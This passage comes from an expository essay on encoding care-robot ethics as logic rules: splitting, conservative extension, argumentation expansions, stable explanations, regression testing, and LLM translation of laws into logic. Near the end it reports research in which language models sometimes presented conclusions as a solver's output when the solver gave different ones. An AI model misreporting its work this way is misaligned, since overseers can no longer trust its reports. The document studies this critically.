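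2. In the top, treat the atoms in X as true and the other atoms in U as false, and find an answer set Y of what remains.

The combined sets X ∪ Y are exactly the answer sets of the whole program, so adding rules only to the top cannot give the robot a new set of conclusions about anything in U.

To protect the verdict `notify`, the designer starts U with that atom, adds every atom in the rules that conclude it, and does the same for each new atom until there are none left to add. She gets `notify`, `missed`, `alone` and `company`. Her colleague may write any rule whose head is not one of these four atoms. He could have added `discreet ← cleaner_in` and made the robot's conversation depend on `discreet`.

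Splitting does not guarantee that the old answer sets survive. Suppose someone wants an alarm to sound when the robot gives a drug, if it isn't sounding already:

```
alarm ← give, not alarm.
```

The rule's head is a new word, so the rule belongs to the top. But in any case where the bottom yields `give`, the top reduces to `alarm ← not alarm`, which has no answer set, so the whole program has none either.

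A stricter form of layering prevents this. A program has exactly one answer set if every condition marked `not` comes from a lower layer than the head of its rule, and every other condition comes from the same layer or a lower one. The rules about Ben, drowsiness and the alarm all make this layering impossible, so a simple check can reject them before anyone runs the robot. However, such a program cannot represent a dilemma as two answer sets, which is how Baldi and colleagues bring the medication dilemma to a person's attention. *Splitting Answer Set Programs with respect to Intensionality Statements (Extended Version)* (2025) loosens the conditions for ordinary splitting to cover programs common in practice that earlier results did not cover.

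The line about the cleaner passes the strict check. To catch it, the designer needs a check more like the one Lifschitz (1993) urges in *Restricted Monotonicity*, which verifies that adding assumptions of a chosen kind never removes a conclusion. In a strictly layered program, she can do this by following each route from a fact to a conclusion and counting the uses of `not` on it. If every route has an even number, adding the fact can never remove the conclusion. The route from `cleaner_in` to `notify` runs through `company` and `alone` and contains one `not`, so the cleaner's arrival may cancel a call for help.

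### Additions that change nothing old

A designer who introduces a new word often wants all the old conclusions to stay the same. Lierler's exact condition for this is that the new program P′ must be a conservative extension of the original program P. This means that deleting the new words from the answer sets of P′ yields the answer sets of P, each exactly once, so no old verdict changes.

The alarm rule shows that a new word is not enough. Lierler proves that one common kind of change always qualifies, namely giving a name to a combination of conditions:

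```
before:   give  ← due, not refuses.

after:    ready ← due, not refuses.
          give  ← ready.
```

The new word must not occur in the old program, and its definition may use only old words. Programmers had long made this change without worrying, though as far as Lierler knew, nobody had formally stated that it was safe. The designer can now add `fetch_water ← ready` without repeating the conditions. But the guarantee doesn't cover later changes. If a colleague takes `ready` to mean that the robot is ready and adds `ready ← charged`, the robot will give the drug whenever its battery is full, even to a patient who refuses.

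An exception is meant to change an earlier verdict, so an exception that works as intended cannot be a conservative extension. Conservative extension is therefore a suitable test for new definitions and for new duties that conflict with nothing already in the file. After adding an exception, the designer has to find out which verdicts changed and decide whether she intended each change.

### Adding arguments

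Designers who work with argumentation frameworks have similar guarantees. An expansion adds arguments or attacks and removes nothing. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) defines a normal expansion as one that adds no attacks between old arguments.

The medication example can start with only G, the argument for giving the drug, and grow as others are added. R is the objection that the patient refuses the drug, and C is the reply that she mistook it for another one. D and P come next. D is the reply to C that she read the name on the packet aloud, so she made no mistake. P is the argument for sending the unused tablet back to the pharmacy, and G attacks P because if the robot gives the tablet, there is nothing to send back.

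| New argument | New attacks | Preferred extensions before | Preferred extensions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R ⇄ G | {G} | {G} and {R} |
| C | C → R | {G} and {R} | {C, G} |
| D | D → C | {C, G} | {D, G} and {D, R} |
| P | G → P | {D, G} and {D, R} | {D, G} and {D, R, P} |

*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) distinguishes several senses in which old conclusions can survive such a change. Under monotony, each old extension is contained in some new one. Under skeptical monotony, every argument that belonged to all the old extensions belongs to all the new ones. Adding R satisfies monotony but not skeptical monotony, because giving the drug remains defensible but is no longer the only defensible choice. Adding C satisfies skeptical monotony, because no argument was common to both old extensions and so none could be lost, but it violates monotony, because withholding the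 drug is no longer defensible. Adding D violates both conditions, and adding P satisfies both.

P attacks none of the old arguments. *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (2020) calls such an addition a weak expansion and links it to splitting methods. Under the grounded and preferred criteria, a weak expansion does not change the status of any old argument. The paper also notes that weak expansions look more like an academic exercise than a part of real arguments. People mostly speak up to object, just as designers mostly add exceptions to change a verdict.

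*Disagree and Commit* (2025) uses a more useful guarantee called weak cautious monotony. Under this principle, a normal expansion can remove arguments from an accepted set only if it adds an attack on that set. Preferred and grounded extensions satisfy the principle because, if nothing new attacks the set, it has the same attackers as before and the same counterattacks against them. So whenever the robot abandons a position, it can show the patient a new objection.

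Stable extensions lack this property. Suppose two arguments, a and b, attack each other, so that {a} and {b} are both stable. Adding an argument c that attacks itself, and that b attacks, leaves {b} as the only stable extension, although a has no new attacker. *Disagree and Commit* shows the same fault in stage semantics, a related criterion. A robot that relied on either could change its decision about a patient without having a new objection to cite.

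Oikarinen and Woltran, in *Characterizing Strong Equivalence for Argumentation Frameworks*, developed a version of strong equivalence for argumentation because people keep adding to arguments. Under the stable criterion, every attack affects the outcome for some possible addition, except an attack on another argument by one that also attacks itself. A designer who simplifies a framework by deleting attacks that currently make no difference may therefore change how it handles later objections.

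### Explanations that survive new facts

New facts can undermine an explanation even if nobody touches the rules. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Stable Normative Explanations*, ask when this cannot happen. They work in defeasible logic, where a theory consists of facts, rules that allow exceptions, and priorities that settle conflicts between rules. Keep the rules and priorities fixed, and let F be a consistent set of facts of the kind that no rule can conclude:

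```
F explains v           if the theory with facts F proves v
F explains v stably    if, in addition, the theory proves v
                       for every consistent larger set of such facts
```

*Argumentation and explanation in the law* illustrates this with an example adapted from Australian commercial law, here in slightly different notation:

```
s1:  lends                                        ⇒  violation
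s2:  lends, has_licence                           ⇒  no violation
s3:  lends, acts_for_another, other_has_licence   ⇒  no violation
s4:  lends, banned                                ⇒  violation

     s2 > s1    s3 > s1    s4 > s2    s4 > s3
```

If the only known fact is that someone lends money, the theory proves a violation, but the explanation is unstable because a licence would reverse the verdict. If the regulator has also banned that person, the explanation is stable because rule s4 overrides both rules that could excuse the lending, so no further fact about licences can reverse the verdict.

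The same test is useful in the care home. In the four-line program about the patient with dementia, her refusal alone is an unstable reason for withholding the drug, because learning that she lacks capacity would reverse the decision. Her refusal together with her advance refusal is a stable reason, so a nurse who is given it no longer needs to ask about the diagnosis.

*Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to argumentation and makes it stricter. The explanation itself must still hold after the new facts are added, so it is not enough for the theory to reach the same verdict through a different explanation.

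Some legal facts are themselves permissions or duties that come from other laws. Australia's rules on spent convictions, for example, let people withhold old convictions, but not when another law requires or permits a body to collect information about people who work with children. Governatori and colleagues also define deontic stability, which means that no added obligation or permission can overturn a conclusion, although an ordinary fact still may. A care home that expects new regulations could look for explanations with this stability.

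Checking stability is hard. For a given set of facts, a computer can find in polynomial time everything that a defeasible theory proves, but deciding whether an explanation is stable is coNP-complete, and deciding whether it is unstable is NP-complete. Each further fact may turn out true, turn out false or stay unknown, so three open questions allow 27 situations and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Showing that an explanation is stable means ruling out every situation in which it fails, while finding one such situation is enough to show that it is unstable. Governatori and colleagues conclude that a system that questions a user to find out which facts would secure a legal outcome is not feasible in general without further shortcuts. The check is feasible for a rule about one drug, where only three or four facts could matter.

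Stability also depends on the rules staying the same. If parliament lets banned lenders trade with a court's approval, an explanation that cited the ban stops being stable once someone encodes the new exception.

### Rerunning settled cases

None of these guarantees covers a new exception meant for one group of patients that may also affect another. To check for such effects, the designer can keep a collection of tests and rerun them all after every change, as programmers do. Each test is a settled case, consisting of the facts about a patient, the verdict people agreed on, and the reason they gave. Before adding an exception, she notes which cases it should change. Afterwards she computes every answer set for every case, so that she also notices when a verdict now holds in only some answer sets or a program no longer has any.

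She should compare the reasons too. Suppose the robot withholds a drug when a patient refuses it, under a rule that allows exceptions, and the designer adds two lines about confused patients:

```
k1:      withhold ← refuses, not ab(k1).

added:   ab(k1)   ← confused.
         withhold ← confused.
```

A patient who refuses a drug while confused gets the same verdict before and after the new rule is added, so a test that checks only verdicts passes. But the reason has changed: the robot used to withhold the drug because she refused it, and now withholds it because she is confused, so her refusal no longer affects the decision. The difference would matter to the patient, and to a nurse who has to decide whether to offer the tablet again once the confusion passes.

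Rerunning old cases can miss a fault in a new rule because the cases may not record the facts the rule depends on. If the designer recorded a missed dose last year, she probably did not write down whether the cleaner was in the house. When she reruns that case after her colleague's change, the system cannot derive `cleaner_in`, so it notifies the nurse and the test passes. Replaying the robot's full logs would catch the fault if the logs include facts that seemed irrelevant at the time.

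She can also let a solver look for cases that nobody has recorded. She puts the old and new versions of the rules into one program, gives their conclusions different names, and adds:

```
{missed}.   {cleaner_in}.
differ ← notify_old, not notify_new.
differ ← notify_new, not notify_old.
⊥ ← not differ.
```

The braces let the solver make each fact true or false, and the last line discards every situation in which the versions agree. For the change about the cleaner, the solver returns one situation, a missed dose while the cleaner is in. The designer can show that case to a nurse, who can say that it is wrong without reading any rules. The method works when each version has exactly one answer set for every combination of facts. If the new version has none for some combination, the combined program has none there either, so the solver does not report this failure, which is the worst kind.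 The designer therefore has to check separately for missing answer sets, which strict layering would rule out.

This search compares only the conclusions she thought to name. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) presents a program called rio that computes all the obligations a set of norms produces in a given situation, instead of checking one proposed obligation at a time. Steen takes this approach because an agent who can only ask about particular obligations may miss an important one. Someone testing a change may miss an important conclusion in the same way.

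One of Steen's examples, a well-known puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, shows how a new rule can add an obligation that a tester misses. You ought to help your neighbour, and if you help, you ought to tell him you are coming. Suppose you are not going to help. In the version of the logic that tolerates violated norms, these two norms produce no further obligation. Now suppose we add a third norm, under which you ought not to tell him you are coming if you do not help. A tester who asks whether you ought to help, and whether you ought to tell him, gets "no" to both questions before and after the change. She sees the new duty not to tell him only if she compares the full lists of obligations.

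Finally, the designer has to keep old versions of the rules. If a patient asks in June why the robot withheld her drug in March, the June rules may give a different reason, or imply that the robot should have given her the drug. A truthful answer requires the March rules and the facts the robot had when it made the decision.

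## What the written reasons leave out

A nurse who looks up the March decision can learn that the robot withheld the drug because the patient refused it, but not what the patient did. The patient may have said no, talked back to the television, or kept her mouth shut because a tooth hurt. The knowledge base may record any of these as the single fact `refuses`, and the explanation goes back no further.

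Rules can make transparent only the part of a decision that comes after the system has the facts. Following one decision from the sensors to the action shows how much happens before that.

### From the microphone to the warning

The eldercare robot that warns patients who refuse their medicine works in five steps:

| Step | What the robot does | What an explanation can cite |
|---|---|---|
| sense | takes readings from its sensors | nothing |
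| perceive | marks "refused medication" as true or false | the mark |
| score | scores each action on each duty, using a decision tree | the scores |
| rank | compares the scores, using a learned principle | the clause and the differences |
| act | warns the patient | the action |

The arguments that Liao and colleagues use to explain the robot's choices start from the scores, so they mainly cover the ranking. They define a situation as the perceptions that are true and the negation of all the others, so no perception can be marked "unknown". If the microphone misses a refusal, the robot therefore treats it as no refusal, as it would under negation as failure.

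Suppose patients refuse 100 of every 1,000 doses. The robot detects 90 percent of these refusals, but it also records a refusal for 5 percent of the doses that patients accept. It therefore misses 10 refusals and records 90 real ones and 45 false ones, so a third of the refusals on record never happened. In all 55 mistaken cases, the rules may work perfectly, and the explanation will contain no error of logic.

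The written reasons also leave out where the duty scores come from. The robot's ten perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, though some cannot occur. Each combination needs 42 scores, which the decision tree works out from the ethicist's examples. A patient who reads that autonomy scored −1 can't tell whether the ethicist chose that score for a case like hers or the tree derived it from a different case.

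The fact `lacks_capacity` comes from a person, but it is no clearer than one from a sensor. A patient may be able to decide about a headache tablet but not about surgery, and may be more lucid in the morning than at night. The fact does not include the date, the assessor or the decision it applies to. If a doctor entered it two years ago after an infection, the robot will still use it today.

A designer can move some of this into the rules:

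```
refuses ← said_no, not ab(speech).
refuses ← mouth_shut, not ab(camera).
ab(speech) ← television_on.
```

An explanation can now cite the sign the robot relied on, and a nurse can see why it ignored a "no" spoken while the television was on. But `said_no` still has to come from outside the rules, probably from a neural network that classifies sounds. Even if the designer extends the rules closer to the sensors, they will still start from facts that no rule explains.

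When a person disputes one of those facts, making the robot more transparent may not settle the matter. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a family healthcare robot that contradicts what someone remembers, and varied how transparent and sociable it was. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between the conditions on any of five scales. One scale measured how transparent they thought the robot was, so participants did not reliably see the more transparent robot as more transparent. If a patient insists that she has already taken her tablet, explaining the rule about missed doses does not help her find out who is right.

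### Applying a word like "harm"

Some facts are uncertain even when everyone agrees on what happened. "Harm", for example, is open-textured, meaning that people have to decide whether it applies in some cases. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, point out that legal drafters choose phrases such as "due care" on purpose, to keep the law flexible. A rule that forbids the robot to cause harm is easy to read, but it doesn't settle whether the robot may wake a patient for her tablet or remind her about incontinence pads in front of her daughter. If the knowledge base simply labels some events as harmful, whoever wrote the labels has already decided such cases.

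The designer can write the answer down:

```
harm ← injury.
harm ← pain(N), N ≥ 4.
harm ← humiliation.
```

A family can now object that 4 is too high. But "humiliation" is as open to interpretation as "harm" was, and the pain score may come from a program that classifies faces.

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, distinguish brute facts, which describe what happened, from institutional facts, which describe what it amounts to, such as whether an utterance is a threat or a bike is a vehicle. Constitutive norms are used to derive institutional facts from brute facts, so stakeholders who disagree about what counts as a threat can propose competing norms. All stakeholders share the same brute facts and cannot use their norms to challenge them.

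It therefore matters where the designer draws the line between brute and institutional facts, and it is easy to draw it in the wrong place. Pardo and colleagues, using the smart speaker from the Jiminy example, list "D finds a threat" among the brute facts, where D is the device. By their own account, whether something is a threat is an institutional fact. Once the finding is in the shared list, the user can no longer argue that she was quoting a film, even though the speaker's decision to report her depends on that finding.

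### Whether explanations help

An explanation with these gaps might still be useful to the person who receives it. Liao and colleagues chose to build justifications because of an experiment that Ye and Johnson (1995) reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, which compared justifications with traces and accounts of strategy. In the experiment, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes most.

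The experiment measured whether auditors came to accept the system's conclusions, not whether they understood them. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. Care is such a field, but a persuasive explanation is also most dangerous there, because a nurse who accepts wrong advice may never find out it was wrong. The result also supports the eldercare robot's explanations less than it seems to, because they cite a clause and some scores without giving grounds for either, which makes them closer to traces.

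*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports a newer experiment that included people who received no explanation. Winikoff studied programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to the office kitchen for coffee. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee and that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. A contrastive explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one needs only two parts, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew longer.

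Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 responses after removing careless or inconsistent ones. Each participant read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. The median trust scores, out of 5, were:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
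| full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| none | 3.33 | 3.5 |

The two medians for full explanations are swapped elsewhere in the paper, but this doesn't change the order of the groups. People trusted the systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who were given no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

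The experiment provides less evidence about understanding, because participants rated their own and the contrastive group gave higher ratings in only one scenario. More trust was a good outcome because the systems were trustworthy, but the experiment leaves open whether either kind of explanation would have helped anyone notice a bad decision. Contrastive explanations can also leave out the reason someone wants. One compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which would have explained why the robot didn't wait.

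Doctors are a more relevant audience for a care robot. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) surveyed eight specialists from two hospitals about ten real patients who had lost consciousness. A statistical model classified each case as epilepsy, fainting or psychogenic seizures. The researchers turned its output into three kinds of argument, which cited evidence for the diagnosis, described what would have changed it, or ruled out the alternatives.

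For the first kind of argument, the researchers took the two features that had most influenced the model. If medical experts had not listed those features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential ones that the experts had listed. These replacements must make an argument more plausible to a doctor, but they also make it a worse account of why the model chose the diagnosis. A high rating for such an argument would not be evidence that the doctor understood the model.

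Presentation can also sway people. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, showed members of the public and medical students explanations of a cancer risk calculator's predictions. One method of explanation at first seemed to make people trust the explanations more and feel they understood them better than another method did. When the researchers controlled for format, this advantage remained only when the first method was presented as text and the other as charts. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, while explanations of what would have changed the outcome generally lowered understanding. This is encouraging for rule-based explanations, but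 people who find an explanation easy may still be unable to use it.

A better test would give nurses the explanation of one decision, describe a new patient, and ask them what the robot will do. It would also include decisions based on a false `refuses`, to find out whether the explanation makes nurses more or less likely to check. There is no such evidence yet for systems like Jiminy. Pardo and colleagues say their laboratory is developing a platform for user studies.

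### Rules from ordinary sentences

McCarthy admired how easily people extend a story in English, and language models seem to let anyone add a rule just as easily. A nurse could type "hold the sedative if she has had a fall", and the model would write the logic. This is appealing because encoding rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. WWTF, the Vienna research fund behind the norm acquisition project that Horty co-leads, describes putting norms into a form machines can act on as a central open problem.

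Horner and colleagues had models translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies handle complaints, and compared the results with experts' rules. Zin and colleagues used 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines on roads. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested translation indirectly. Five models turned clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, and a solver determined whether a given statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither.

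| Evaluation | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horner and colleagues | GPT-4o with extra training | 36 of its 45 rules fully matched one of the experts' 52 |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11, 12 or 15 of 20 rules correct, depending on the method |
| Wang and colleagues | five models | 42.1 to 74.5 percent of the solver's answers correct |

Two of Wang and colleagues' five models scored below the 48 percent achievable by always giving the most common answer. In the German test, the method that scored 11 started from sentences rewritten in a restricted, logic-like English. Rewriting the language first therefore does not reliably solve the problem.

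The kinds of error matter more to a designer than the totals, because some are much harder to notice than others. Under the Australian code, a company must not close a complaint unless the customer agrees or certain other conditions hold. One translation contained all the permissions to close a complaint but not the prohibition they are exceptions to:

```
written:   complaint, consent  ⇒  permitted to close
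missing:   complaint           ⇒  obliged not to close
```

Each line that the model wrote is correct. Without the missing one, the program never objects when a company closes a complaint.

Other errors concern small words. GPT-4.1 wrote "and" for "or" under one method in a German rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. No method captured the rule that a driver must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model also tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into prohibitions with no end. Where a law required a safe distance, it wrote the condition `safe_distance` without defining it, which is faithful to the law but doesn't provide the number a car needs.

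Mismatched names are the errors that matter most for elaboration tolerance, because a new exception has an effect only if it uses the same names as the rule it modifies. When one paragraph of the Australian code referred to three others, models invented suitable conditions, such as one for compliance with clause 8.2.1(c), but did not use them again when translating the clauses themselves. As a result, no rule could establish that a company had complied. The misspelt prohibition in the double-effect program was a similar fault. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of the names already in use, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. Adding an English sentence to a policy is easy, but someone still has to check how its translation connects with the rest of the program.

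Models can also add premises that nobody wrote. One contract clause in the study by Wang and colleagues required each party to return materials on request. The translation added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause does not contain, and a solver will treat them as terms of the contract.

### How far to trust the error rates

Human experts disagree too, which complicates any count of errors. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules were identical, and only about 3 percent had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, between 26 and 53 percent did. A model's translation that differs from the experts' version may therefore still be defensible. Some models lost marks for including a duty that the reference version had missed.

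The models in these tests are also no longer the best. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, studied translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean, a language whose checker verifies that a statement is well formed. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2 percent of 227 statements, but only 57.7 percent passed a test of whether the translation kept the original meaning. Most of the gain in validity came from letting the agent revise its work when the checker reported errors, and nearly half of the additional valid translations failed the test of meaning. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better. An automatic judge rejected 54 of their translations, and a review found real errors in only 4.

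Current models would very likely make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or" in laws as well. But a textbook theorem usually has a definite meaning, while a law that requires a safe distance doesn't specify the number, so even a better translator can't extract it. Someone has to choose the number, and if the model does so silently, the nurse who typed the sentence won't know there was a choice.

One remedy is to have people review the translation. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a system in which the user describes a situation and names some principles, such as beneficence and privacy. A model proposes rules in English and gives its reasons for them. The user edits the rules, gives each ethical feature a weight from 1 to 5, and then reviews the code that the model writes from them. The system shows the resulting plan beside one made without the rules, so the user can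 see their effect. In an earlier evaluation of the method, code generation succeeded 82.2 percent of the time. Reviewing the code requires familiarity with a planning language, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the intended users are unlikely to have. The people best able to judge the ethics can therefore check the English rules, but they probably can't check the code that the robot will run.

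### Valid reasoning from the wrong rule

Suppose a care home's policy is to hold a sedative if the patient has fallen or hit her head, and a model translates the exception with "and":

```
give   ← due, not ab(r1).
ab(r1) ← fell, hit_head.
```

A patient falls in the bathroom. Nobody knows whether she hit her head. The program gives her the sedative, and its explanation is a correct proof:

```
give, because
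    due, and
    not ab(r1), because
        fell, and
        not hit_head
```

In English, the proof reads, "A dose is due. She fell, but there is no evidence that she hit her head, so the exception does not apply." This sounds as if someone has considered the fall. A night nurse who checks each step will find that it follows from the one below. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the rules and facts the proof starts from, and one of the rules here is not the home's policy. The proof makes this mistaken rule look like the policy. If the nurse had been given no explanation, she might have looked up the policy herself.

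Checking by machine can miss the same error. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried this on Texas transport and wildlife laws. Rules that failed the test had drifted from the original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, so failing is evidence of drift. When a rule fails, the method identifies the step that probably went wrong and tries to repair it.

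The sedative rule would pass, though, if only the first translation was wrong. The model would turn `fell, hit_head` into "if she has fallen and hit her head", and then back into `fell, hit_head`. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct. A nurse who compared the model's English sentence with the original would be more likely to notice the "and".

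Testing the rule on cases also helps, if someone checks the results closely. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three translations by a model from January 2024 that people wrongly accepted as correct. One, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface, which makes the distance between a point 400 kilometres up and the ground beneath it zero.

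### Knowing where to object

Despite these faults, an error in a written rule stays in place until someone finds it. The person who wrote the falls policy could read the proof above, stop at "but", and know which line to correct and that correcting it would change the decision. A system like s(CASP) reaches its conclusion through the rules that its explanation cites, whereas Wang and colleagues point out that the reasoning a language model writes out often reflects rules of thumb instead of logical inference.

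The advantage disappears if a language model stands in for the engine, so a care home that wants a proof has to run the engine itself. Wang and colleagues also asked their models to work out the answers themselves from the logical versions. This was more accurate than running the solver, with the best model reaching 83 percent instead of 74.5. But all five models sometimes presented a conclusion as the solver's when running the solver gave a different one. The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for one model to 52.5 percent for another, which falls to 28.6 percent if its invalid code is excluded.

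Defenders of rule-based systems can admit that the written reasons are incomplete and still argue that people can find the gaps. Kakas thinks an explanation should reveal the machine's factual assumptions as well as its values. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar case for argumentation, which can turn a disagreement into a process people can inspect, with rules about who may say what, what counts as relevant and when the exchange ends.

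Finding the gaps can be quite mechanical. A program can list every fact that its explanation uses and that no rule establishes. For the patient with dementia who refused her drug in advance, there are four:

| Fact | What to ask | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| `due` | Which prescription is this, and is it current? | the pharmacist |
| `refuses` | What did she say or do? | a nurse who was present |
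| `lacks_capacity` | Who assessed her, when, and for which decision? | her doctor |
| `advance_refusal` | Does it cover this drug, and did she withdraw it? | her family |

Wang and colleagues suggest a way to shorten such lists for lawyers. When the solver can't reach a conclusion, the solver would search for the smallest set of further assumptions that would settle the question, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. The lawyer could then focus on the few assumptions that matter without spelling out all the background knowledge in advance. The same search could tell a nurse which uncertain fact to check before the robot acts.

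A list of reasons like this contains only what the designer included terms for. If the patient kept her mouth shut because a tooth hurt, the list doesn't mention it, because the knowledge base has no fact about toothache. But to answer the question about `refuses`, someone has to ask her what she meant, and she can point to the tooth.
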